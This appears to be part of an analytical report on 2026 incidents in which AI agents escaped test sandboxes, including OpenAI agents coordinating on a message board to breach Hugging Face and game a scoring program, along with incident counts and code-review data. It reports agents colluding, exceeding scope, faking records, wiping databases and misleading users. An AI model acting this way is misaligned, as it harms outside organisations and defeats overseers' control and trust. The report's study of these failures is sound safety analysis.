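OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, often with no direct internet connection. Agents need to install software, so they had access to an internal service that stored packages and fetched new ones from the internet. In its 26 August technical report, OpenAI traces the breach to training runs in May, when agents began to misuse that service.

On 8 May, an agent had a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. It tried to get online by attacking the package service, but failed and happened to leave a file there. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem deliberately left a note there, asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found the notes and added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that should have been working alone. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly with information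 from the board. An OpenAI team noticed some of this around the same time.

On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the test and the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The activity continued until 4 July, when it overloaded the package service. Responders then found the intrusion, blocked the route the agents had used, and rebuilt the service, which erased the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of detection and response did not realise how significant the board was. Testing resumed on 7 July.

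Just after midnight on 8 July, agents got past the rebuilt service and back onto the internet through a flaw that OpenAI and the software's maker hadn't known about. By that afternoon, they had a new message board. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. The next day, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers, and they also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

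Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI-assisted monitoring caught the attack. The company then asked commercial AI models to help analyse it, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company had to use an open-weight model instead.

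OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. Two days later, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about a different attack, in which agents gained administrator control of one of the company's research clusters. By then, OpenAI's agents had been getting onto the internet for 11 days since the rebuild. While investigating, staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and, on 20 July, connected the two cases. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement the next day.

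### What METR and Redwood found

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

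OpenAI chose the period the researchers could study, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with them. The investigation didn't cover the May training runs, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of the safeguards, or how the behaviour arose in training. The researchers couldn't run the main model themselves. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where METR's report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

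OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them communicated on the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Their behavior resembles the copying in Vaid's experiments, but it happened on real systems. The researchers studied only agents that found the board, so they can't say whether the others would have joined.

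OpenAI first said the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. METR's explanation is that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could pass its checks without doing the tasks. In ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use the flaw to retrieve a flag, like those in AISI's hacking tests. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and thought the scoring program would check how they got each flag.

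Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, METR classified 97 as interested in the scoring program and 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, so OpenAI's first account was incomplete but not wrong. The scoring check the agents expected did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test, so they could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it". A few refused to take part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes another agent that stopped because it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, then went ahead when a second agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. This behaviour was fragile because the agent knew the rule but abandoned it at the urging of another agent that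 had no authority to overrule it. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but found none that did so.

About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of some of the agent's actions. The false records METR found were small trials of a method for deceiving the scoring program. METR saw little sign that agents were trying to deceive people at OpenAI, but this is probably its least certain finding. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied heavily on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. One of these agents summarised a plainly malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was either. METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled it. The findings on the number of messages and the overall course of the attack are better supported, because the researchers could trace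 messages on the board to the agents that wrote them.

### Protections that were off, absent or ignored

OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from helping with cyberattacks. A test of hacking ability can't run with those filters on, so this was reasonable as long as the sandbox held. But the agents also ran without other protections that customers get, such as standing instructions for coding agents to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions.

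After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how readily its agents compromise systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, it found that this tendency can fall more than 100-fold when the agents run with the instructions and surrounding software used in its products. This is the company's own estimate of what might have happened, and it reported the ratio without the two underlying rates. The drop may not always be so large, since OpenAI says only that the tendency "can" fall by that much.

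A hundredfold drop for each agent also wouldn't mean a hundredfold drop in the chance of a breach. With tens of thousands of agents running, a few might still have tried, and a single discovery could bring in hundreds of others through the board. But the attack depended on cooperation, and with so few willing participants it might never have started.

OpenAI could have monitored the agents' reasoning and still measured their hacking ability, because a monitor can read a chain of thought and alert staff without blocking anything. It already used such monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. It estimates that the monitoring system it had in late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

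That estimate is also OpenAI's own, and it applies to a system the company deployed after the breach. In its retrospective reviews, OpenAI used what it knew about the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, which is easier than catching it the first time. Still, the agents described their plans openly, so a monitor would plausibly have noticed something.

It is less certain that anyone would have acted on the alert. Staff had seen the message board in late May and again on 27 June, but did not stop the tests either time. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It has since set rules for who must respond and when they must pause a run.

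Many agents also had a task they couldn't complete and no accepted way to stop. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR cites the test creators' estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way.

The impossible tasks may not explain all of that difference. Agents with unsolved tasks probably kept working longer, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. Training had also rewarded some of the same conduct. In one run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed systems they weren't meant to touch, and some earned high scores by doing so.

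### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases among its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents, the earliest from April.

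The tests ran in environments belonging to Irregular, a security company that Anthropic had hired. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have access. They didn't have to defeat any barrier to reach the internet, and they got into the organisations' systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

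Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but this doesn't measure how often Claude attacks real systems when it has the chance, because most of the runs may never have presented a real target that looked like part of the exercise. Four of the six runs came from a scenario in which the invented company shared its name with a real website. If Anthropic had run that scenario ten times as often, the overall rate could have been several times higher with no change in the model. Even if the three incidents were independent, so few would be compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1 incident in 16,000 runs to 1 in 228,000.

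Three different models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

| Model | What it did | Reaction to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it wasn't |
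| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Opus 4.7 was the oldest of the three models, and the research model was the newest. Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but it warns that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. The models faced different scenarios and clues, and two of the models appear in only one run each.

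Mythos 5 doesn't fit the supposed trend well. Early in its run, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then took the date on the computers, 2026, as evidence that the setting was staged. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5 performed unusually poorly on tests of recklessness and biased reasoning. When the company recreated the incidents in simulation, its models took harmful actions only after stating that the setting was simulated. AISI's simulations, described earlier, suggest that Mythos 5 often used this belief as an excuse rather than making an honest mistake.

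Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. That fairly describes how the models got online, but it describes the behavior of Opus 4.7 less well, because the model kept attacking a system it had identified as real. Anthropic itself says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to "fall short of ideal behavior".

### The AISI, Meta and Moonshot cases

AISI's own tests produced an incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models, with the developers' filters turned off and internet access deliberately left on. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence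 that the actions caused harm, but in several cases it credits human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

AISI says no agent tried to break out of the sandbox. AISI's prompts sometimes led agents to believe, wrongly, that they couldn't complete the exercise without exceeding its scope. But some agents exceeded the scope even when they had everything they needed to finish within it.

AISI's ten runs in 122 is about 1 in 12, nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate, but neither figure is a base rate for AI agents in general. AISI included failed attempts from a single difficult exercise in which every agent could get online, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins across a very large and varied set of runs. AISI's runs also weren't independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents used.

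Meta's case resembles Anthropic's. Meta said in a statement quoted by CTV News that one of its models had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" after Irregular inadvertently gave it internet access. According to IBM, Irregular said the incident involved no sandbox escape or sophisticated attack.

ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular traced the Anthropic and Meta cases to the same problem in its test environments, and that Irregular also ran the environment in a separate incident with OpenAI's models. The Anthropic and Meta cases are therefore not independent evidence of how often testers make mistakes. They do offer some evidence about the models, because systems from different developers attacked outsiders when the same supplier left internet access open.

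In August, the security company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had accessed the internet during a test. The model found the test answers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and attacked nobody. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports that Frontier Security said it hadn't meant to allow internet access. Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark*, reports that Frontier Security blamed the model's lack of guardrails, while AISI blamed Frontier Security's configuration of the test. Moonshot had not responded when Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot's AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* appeared.

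### How the breaches came to light

| Case | Internet access | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but agents found a way through | Hugging Face caught the intrusion, and OpenAI later traced it to its own agents |
| Anthropic | Left open by mistake | Anthropic reviewed old transcripts |
| AISI | Allowed on purpose | A security alert flagged unusual data leaving its systems |
| Meta | Left open by mistake | The Information reported it, and Meta confirmed it |
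| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Left open by mistake | The tester published its findings |

AISI caught its incident fastest. It stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but by then the agents had been acting out of bounds for up to three days. The alert came from general network monitoring because nobody had built a monitor for the test itself.

The Anthropic case is the most worrying for anyone trying to count breaches. When Anthropic published its findings, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed that Claude had been in its systems. Anthropic had also missed all three incidents, the earliest for about three months, and began looking only because OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face.

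The known cases are therefore a minimum. A company won't report any incidents if it has never searched its old transcripts, or if it searched them and kept quiet about what it found. In its review, OpenAI also found a few accounts that its models had accessed during other tests. The cluster of disclosures in the summer of 2026 doesn't establish that breaches were becoming more common, because companies had only just started to look for them.

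### Ordinary mistakes or growing capability?

The National CIO Review's *Meta AI Model Hacks External System During Security Test* suggests that the problem is less the models than how companies test them. Most of the cases fit that reading. At Irregular, internet access was already on, so it didn't take an advanced model to create an opening. AISI opened the connection itself. OpenAI ran its agents without monitors it already had, gave many of them the same login to a shared service, and missed repeated warnings. If these were ordinary security failures, standard precautions should prevent similar ones, and the incidents are little evidence of whether containment can keep up with capability.

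Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications of the attack on Hugging Face. The strongest support for this view comes from the days after 6 July. OpenAI had found an intrusion, closed the route and rebuilt the service. Less than a day after testing resumed, agents were online again by a new route. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox. A misconfiguration can explain why a route was open, but not why agents found another so soon after staff closed the first.

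Of all the cases, this breach comes closest to the new flaws in well-maintained sandboxes that the search argument predicts, but it isn't a perfect example. The design exposed a service with internet access to thousands of agents at once. Although the breach involved new flaws, when agents took over OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July, they also relied on a recently published flaw that OpenAI hadn't yet fixed on the machine.

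AISI's exercise comes closer to a comparison between models, because all seven ran with open internet access and without the developers' filters. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models stayed in bounds in all 44 of their runs. Internet access can't explain these differences, since every model had it. Capability or training might, but the incident report doesn't separate the two.

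Training also seems important in OpenAI's case. METR estimates that an internal research model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5%. OpenAI describes the two models as comparable in scale, but it had trained the research model to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The shares don't show how likely each model's agents were to take part in the attack, because the total number of agents running on each model is unknown. Still, they suggest that a developer can make an agent much more dangerous by improving particular skills, without making the model larger.

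The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because the same mistake can do more damage when the agent is more capable. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". When Frontier Security made a similar mistake with Kimi K3, the only reported damage was a spoiled test result, whereas an open connection with Mythos 5 led to malicious code on 15 strangers' computers.

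It is still unknown how much of the damage was due to capability. None of the investigators reported running the same tests on older models, and in OpenAI's case nobody has separated the effects of the impossible tasks, the long running times, the message board and the missing safeguards. Several of those conditions came from OpenAI's own decisions, though the company may be right that the breach resulted from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". AISI also ran its exercise without filters and, in some runs, gave agents a task that seemed impossible within the rules but was not.

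If OpenAI had stopped the tests on 27 June and kept them stopped until it understood the message board, its models would have been just as capable and the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened. To that extent, the breach was a failure to use the protections and warnings available. But while people had more than a week to act on that warning before the tests resumed, the agents, once inside Hugging Face, needed less than 13 hours to gain control of several groups of servers, much of that time on a Saturday night.

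## Records from AI systems in everyday use

The agents in the 2026 breaches were taking hacking tests, often without their usual protections. Most agents do more routine work, such as repairing software or sorting email, and if capable systems are fragile, they should fail at that work too. More than a billion people now use AI, so even rare failures should leave some record.

Users have published hundreds of accounts of AI agents that ignored instructions, got around restrictions or destroyed data. These accounts show that such failures happen, but it is much harder to tell whether the risk is rising, because outsiders don't know how much work the agents did without trouble.

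### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported harms and near misses, drawn largely from the news. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 148 entries between May and July 2026. Only 11 concern agents, cybersecurity or operational misuse, and in at least three of those, suspected criminals were using AI as a tool. Scams and impersonation account for 27 of the 148.

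These numbers partly reflect where the database's editors looked. Reports of faked election videos in Kosovo led Atherton to search back through the local press, which produced a cluster of entries from one small country. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger monitor based on news coverage. It lists about 16,400 "incidents and hazards", and one of the hazards is an open letter from economists about job losses. When newspapers reported that researchers had counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026, the monitor logged the coverage as a single entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

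Careful counts of the same event can differ widely. The AI Security Institute counted 19 out-of-bounds actions in its hacking exercise, but the AI Incident Database lists them all as a single entry, *Incident 1633*.

In an MIT tracker that classifies the database's entries, the share of incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. This may be evidence against growing fragility, but a large increase in deepfake scams would also lower that share, even if capability and robustness failures were becoming more common. Fraud made up a growing share of incidents over the same period, and about half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate images, voices or video.

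### Agents acting outside their instructions

The best public figures on agents that defy their users come from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts that shared a screenshot of an AI system's behaviour or a link to the conversation. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what users or developers want, but their count also includes behaviour that is only covert or only unwanted, such as an agent openly doing something its user had forbidden.

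The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts from between October 2025 and March 2026. One language model discarded about 95% as irrelevant. Another, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents that scored 5 or higher. On a sample of 52 posts, Opus 4.6 agreed with two experts' consensus slightly more closely than the experts had agreed with each other.

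Most of the evidence is moderate. About three quarters of the incidents got a 5, the lowest qualifying score, which allows for partial evidence or some doubt about credibility. No incident got a 9, and only one got an 8. In that incident, an agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and when a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

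Several cases involve the permissions meant to contain an agent. One agent lost access to a chat service and kept posting through another agent's account. A Gemini agent allowed only to make plans reportedly started a second agent with permission to change files. Other agents deceived their users. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 twice told a user that it had saved their files when it hadn't, and the data was lost.

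The researchers found no catastrophic incidents. Most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse, largely because today's agents work mainly with software, where people keep backups. They also acknowledge that the most damaging cases may have been blunders. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may have misunderstood the request, and a more capable agent might not make that mistake. It is less clear that greater capability would stop an agent that understands a restriction and looks for a way around it.

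The study also has some bearing on whether good behaviour in tests carries over to ordinary work. In a few cases, Gemini treated a real user's request as a test in its written reasoning. This shows that models sometimes mistake ordinary use for a test, but a handful of posts is too few to estimate how often.

### A rise that may not be a trend

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month of their study and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. They have continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from AISI. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the observatory counted more than 300 incidents in July, nearly twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 so far in 2026.

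Together, these figures look less like a steady rise. If July had just over 300 incidents, it was close to the level of the month ending 12 March, and June was well below both. Either the count fell during the spring and then rose again, or the Observatory changed how it counts incidents. Reported incidents doubled in July, but one month's rise from a low point is weak evidence of a trend.

Nor does a rise in reports have to mean that agents are getting worse. The number of reported incidents is the product of three things:

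reports = tasks × risk per task × share of incidents that people report

Suppose agents carry out a million tasks one year and four million the next, while people become more alert to misbehaviour.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Risk per task | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Share reported | 10% | 20% |
| Reports | 10 | 40 |

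Incidents double and reports quadruple, even though each task is half as risky as before. The count still matters because the extra 100 incidents harm people, but it doesn't show that the agents have become less reliable.

The same arithmetic could explain the 4.9-fold increase. If people gave agents three times as many tasks in March as in October, and became about 1.6 times as likely to post about an incident, the risk per task would not have changed. If use only doubled and reporting habits stayed the same, the risk per task would have more than doubled. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they have no figures on how much people used agents.

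They tried to allow for attention by comparing credible incidents with all posts that seemed to describe AI misbehaviour, including those with weak evidence. Those posts rose only 1.7-fold, while credible incidents grew nearly three times as fast, so increased discussion alone is unlikely to explain the rise. The rise could still reflect a shift from chatbots to agents, which can delete files and leave a record that users can photograph. Several popular agent products came out during those months, including OpenClaw, an open-source agent that appears repeatedly among the incidents.

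Dividing by a billion users would give a poor measure of risk, because many of them only ask a chatbot questions. Dividing by the number of tasks is better but still imperfect. If people hand over longer tasks each year, the risk per task can rise while the risk per hour of work stays flat.

The count is also certainly too low. Professional developers often can't share what happens inside their companies, and many users wouldn't notice a subtle deception. The missing incidents distort the trend unless their share stays constant, and there is no reason to expect that it will. For example, an agent that got better at hiding its mistakes would appear in fewer posts.

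### What developers find in their own systems

AI companies could calculate a proper failure rate because they hold records of successful tasks as well as failures, but they mostly publish selected cases. METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. It excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR found 18 of the incidents in its own capability tests, took 24 from public documents and received two anonymously from companies. It believes most of the 24 occurred in real use.

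Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's documents and three from OpenAI's. Anthropic describes such cases at length in its system cards, and a company that published less would look better in the catalogue, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both went beyond its task and tried to conceal something. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from their logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be unlikely to get into the catalogue, and METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

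In September 2026, the Axios article *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining a far larger number of incidents, tens of thousands from recent months. An incident counted if a model had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Examples included models bypassing guardrails, escaping sandboxes, hijacking websites, setting up message boards, writing their own prompts and trying to get past monitors.

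That definition is very broad. The total includes both internal testing and real use, and in some tests the companies were deliberately trying to make the models misbehave. It also includes failed attempts, and most of the episodes had caused no known harm outside the companies. A blocked attempt to leave a sandbox is evidence about a model's behaviour, but also evidence that the containment worked.

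Mills's sources added that the companies conduct at least hundreds of thousands of test runs. If 30,000 episodes came from 300,000 runs, the rate would be 10%, and if they came from 30 million, it would be 0.1%. Even this calculation is too simple, because one run can contain several episodes and some episodes didn't come from tests. The figure shows that companies have far more cases to examine than they have published, but it can't be used to estimate how likely an agent is to misbehave in everyday use.

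The severity of the disclosed cases is easier to assess. Mills reports that OpenAI's agents put 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) reports six cases, disclosed by OpenAI on 16 September, in which its models acted without permission by covering up mistakes, making up data or moving files onto the open internet. OpenAI also said its agents had interacted with US government websites in unanticipated ways, but it didn't consider this a breach. The number of breaches therefore depends partly on how "breach" is defined.

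*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. This is another reason OpenAI's incident counts will probably rise, and for a while its record may look worse than that of a competitor that hasn't searched as hard for problems.

Anthropic has published some rates. Mills cites its finding that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs, but those were adversarial tests in which the model couldn't solve the task any other way. Anthropic's estimate for early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, fewer than 0.001% of interactions, covers only forbidden actions that the model tried to hide and that the company detected. Rates calculated the same way for each new model, with testing and real use reported separately, would show the trend better than any of the incident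 totals.

### Two failures and the protections that were missing

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change without his permission. The agent ran destructive commands anyway and wiped the live database (AI Incident Database, Incident 1152). It then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data.

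The freeze was only an instruction. The agent could still act on the live database because development and the working application shared it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had begun automatically separating development and live databases. He also promised a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan changes without making them.

Amazon had a similar failure in December 2025, when its coding agent, Kiro, set out to delete and recreate part of a system, which led to a 13-hour outage at AWS, the company's cloud business. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, which gave the engineer using Kiro broader permissions than intended, and said any other tool could have caused the same problem. Amazon later required a second person to review access to live systems.

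Amazon presented this as a defence of its AI, but it also supports the case for containment. An agent with narrower permissions could have made the same bad decision and done much less damage. Similarly, Replit's agent would have been just as likely to ignore the freeze if it had been working on a copy of the database, but it would have done much less harm. In both cases, the remedy limited the damage from a mistake without making the agent more dependable.

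These remedies were ordinary software practice long before coding agents existed, but they still aren't used everywhere. Among the incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected after the Replit case, Claude Code deleted a live system holding two and a half years of students' submissions. A Google coding agent, asked to clear a cache, wiped an entire drive of photographs and client work without asking for confirmation. Like the test breaches, these incidents suggest that known protections are often missing when they are needed.

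### Twice the code, with no more of it undone

Collections of failures can't show how often things go well. The best evidence on that comes from a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 of them. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later undid did not rise.

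The study estimates that in April 2026 reverts per developer were 1.4 times as high, but pull requests per developer were 1.8 times as high, so reverts had fallen by about a fifth as a share of all changes. Reverts per developer alone would have suggested a decline in quality. If agents were as fragile as the incident reports might suggest, a doubling of output should have brought a large increase in bad changes.

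This is good evidence that AI-written code did not cause many more obvious failures at this company, but weaker evidence about defects nobody noticed. A revert happens only if someone discovers a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of writing a repair. AI makes repairs easier to write, so developers may revert less even when there is just as much to fix. A security flaw can also sit in a program for years before anyone finds it.

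The company's code review also changed during the study. AI came to write about 90% of pull requests. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of developers reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. Approvals without any comment roughly doubled, automated review replaced some human review, and late in the study the company began to let AI approve some changes. He and his colleagues warn that the steady acceptance rate is weak evidence about quality because the review process changed.

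Reverts depend less on that gate, since a bad change can still cause trouble after the company accepts it. But they do depend on people noticing the trouble. If 5% of changes have a serious defect and the company finds and reverts 60% of those, it reverts 3% of all changes. If the defect rate rose to 7.5% and the company found and reverted only 40% of the defective changes, it would still revert 3% of all changes.

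There are also signs that people review code less often when AI helps write it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, and for developers who run fleets of agents it fell from about 50% to below 30%.

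By June 2026, human reviewers were also writing far fewer comments per thousand lines, 36% of the early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for other changes. Better AI-written code can't explain the drop in comments on the other changes. Automated tools may have caught many problems before a person looked, in which case fewer comments would be harmless, or reviewers may have had too much to read.

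Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, expect the more troubling explanation to become common. They argue that the most consequential failures look plausible, and that a long run of satisfactory results leads people to rely on a system more than the evidence warrants. The errors then weaken the checks that would have caught them. The paper argues for this mechanism but does not estimate how often it occurs. The fragility it describes would not show up in incident reports or revert rates until an expensive failure occurred.

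A company could test fairly cheaply whether code quality had fallen after it adopted AI. It could draw random samples of accepted changes from before and after adoption, remove signs of who or what wrote them, and pay experienced engineers to look for defects. If the defect rates were similar, the steady share of reverted changes would be much stronger evidence that quality had held up.

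## Audits of whether safety effort keeps pace with capability

At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of proposed code changes grew faster than the number of people reviewing them. This was easy to see because both can be counted. A similar comparison for AI development as a whole would test the claim that capability is growing faster than safety engineering.

Growth in capability is fairly easy to measure. Epoch AI's index puts models from different companies and years on one scale, and Anthropic has its own version, which it also applies to unreleased models. Safety engineering has no equivalent scale, so people count what goes into it, such as money, staff and papers, or what companies publish about it, such as test results and policies, all of which can mislead.

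### Money, staff and papers

None of the three figures used in this debate measures spending. The 1 to 3% that Bengio and colleagues cited is safety's share of AI publications, the one third they called for is a target, and OpenAI's 20% was computing power promised to one team. Converting 2% of papers into a spending ratio of about 50 to 1 assumes that all papers cost the same and that companies publish the same share of their safety research as of their other AI research.

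Even a ratio taken from a company's accounts would depend heavily on definitions. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on research and development.

| What counts as safety work | Safety spending | Other spending per dollar of safety |
|---|---|---|
| The dedicated safety research team | $100 million | $99 |
| The same team, plus security, monitoring and testing | $500 million | $19 |
| All of these, plus training models to follow instructions | $2 billion | $4 |

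Depending on how they classify the work, a critic could honestly report a 99 to 1 ratio of capability to safety effort, and the company could just as honestly report 4 to 1. Training on human feedback is the hardest item to classify because it can make a model both safer and more useful.

Staff numbers have the same problem, and "keeping pace" can mean several things even when everyone agrees on whom to count. If a company's safety staff grows from 10 to 20 while its capability staff grows from 1,000 to 1,500, the safety staff is growing twice as fast in percentage terms, and the number of capability employees per safety employee falls from 100 to 75. But the gap between the two groups widens from 990 people to 1,480.

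Counts of papers leave out work that companies keep private, and they weigh an unused idea the same as one that every developer adopts. They also can't show whether a company applies what it knows. OpenAI, for example, already had monitors but didn't use them in the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

### Missing test results

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes an annual survey of AI, the AI Index. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the 2026 edition, found that almost all leading developers publish their models' results on capability benchmarks, while results on responsible-AI benchmarks remain sparse. It concluded that the infrastructure for responsible AI is growing but not keeping pace with companies' deployment of AI. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the co-chairs described "a field that is scaling faster than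 the systems around it can adapt."

"Responsible AI" is a much broader category than safety engineering, since it also covers fairness, privacy and explainability. A developer may also have tested a model for safety even if a benchmark result is missing. Anthropic's 1,800 scenarios in a weakened sandbox were a substantial safety test, but a table of common benchmarks would omit them because other companies don't share them. Missing results do prevent comparison between companies, so they are better evidence that outsiders lack grounds for trust than that developers make too little effort.

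Developers also became less open in 2025. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades companies on what they disclose, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40. Falling disclosure can make safety work appear to shrink when companies are only reporting less of it.

Published scores can also overstate how safe a model is. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, several leading models scored "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use, but every model tested did worse when testers tried to jailbreak it.

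The same chapter contains evidence of rising effort. The number of AI governance jobs grew by 17% in 2025, the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11%, and more countries set up AI safety institutes. But the business figures cover organisations in general, not just the few that build the most capable models, and adopting a policy is much easier than building a safeguard. Asked what held them back, 59% of surveyed organisations named gaps in knowledge and 48% named budgets.

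### Report cards for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. Seven outside experts assessed nine AI developers on 37 indicators in six categories. They used evidence up to 3 June from public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator and graded the companies from A to F in each category. The institute averaged the grades and kept each expert's grades confidential.

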